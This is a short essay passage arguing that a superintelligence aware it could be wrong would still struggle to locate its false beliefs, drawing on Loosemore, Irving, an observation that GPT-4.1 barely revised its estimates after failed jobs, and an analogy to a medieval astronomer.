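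Loosemore and his critics agree that a superintelligence would know its beliefs could be wrong. Irving's argument also requires the machine to act on its doubts and look for mistakes in the right places. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates after several failed jobs, even though the failures were good evidence of its own fallibility. A superintelligence would probably handle such evidence much better, but it couldn't identify which of its beliefs were false just from knowing that some might be. An astronomer in 1400 could have admitted that some of his beliefs were false and still spent years checking his arithmetic without questioning whether the Sun orbits the Earth.
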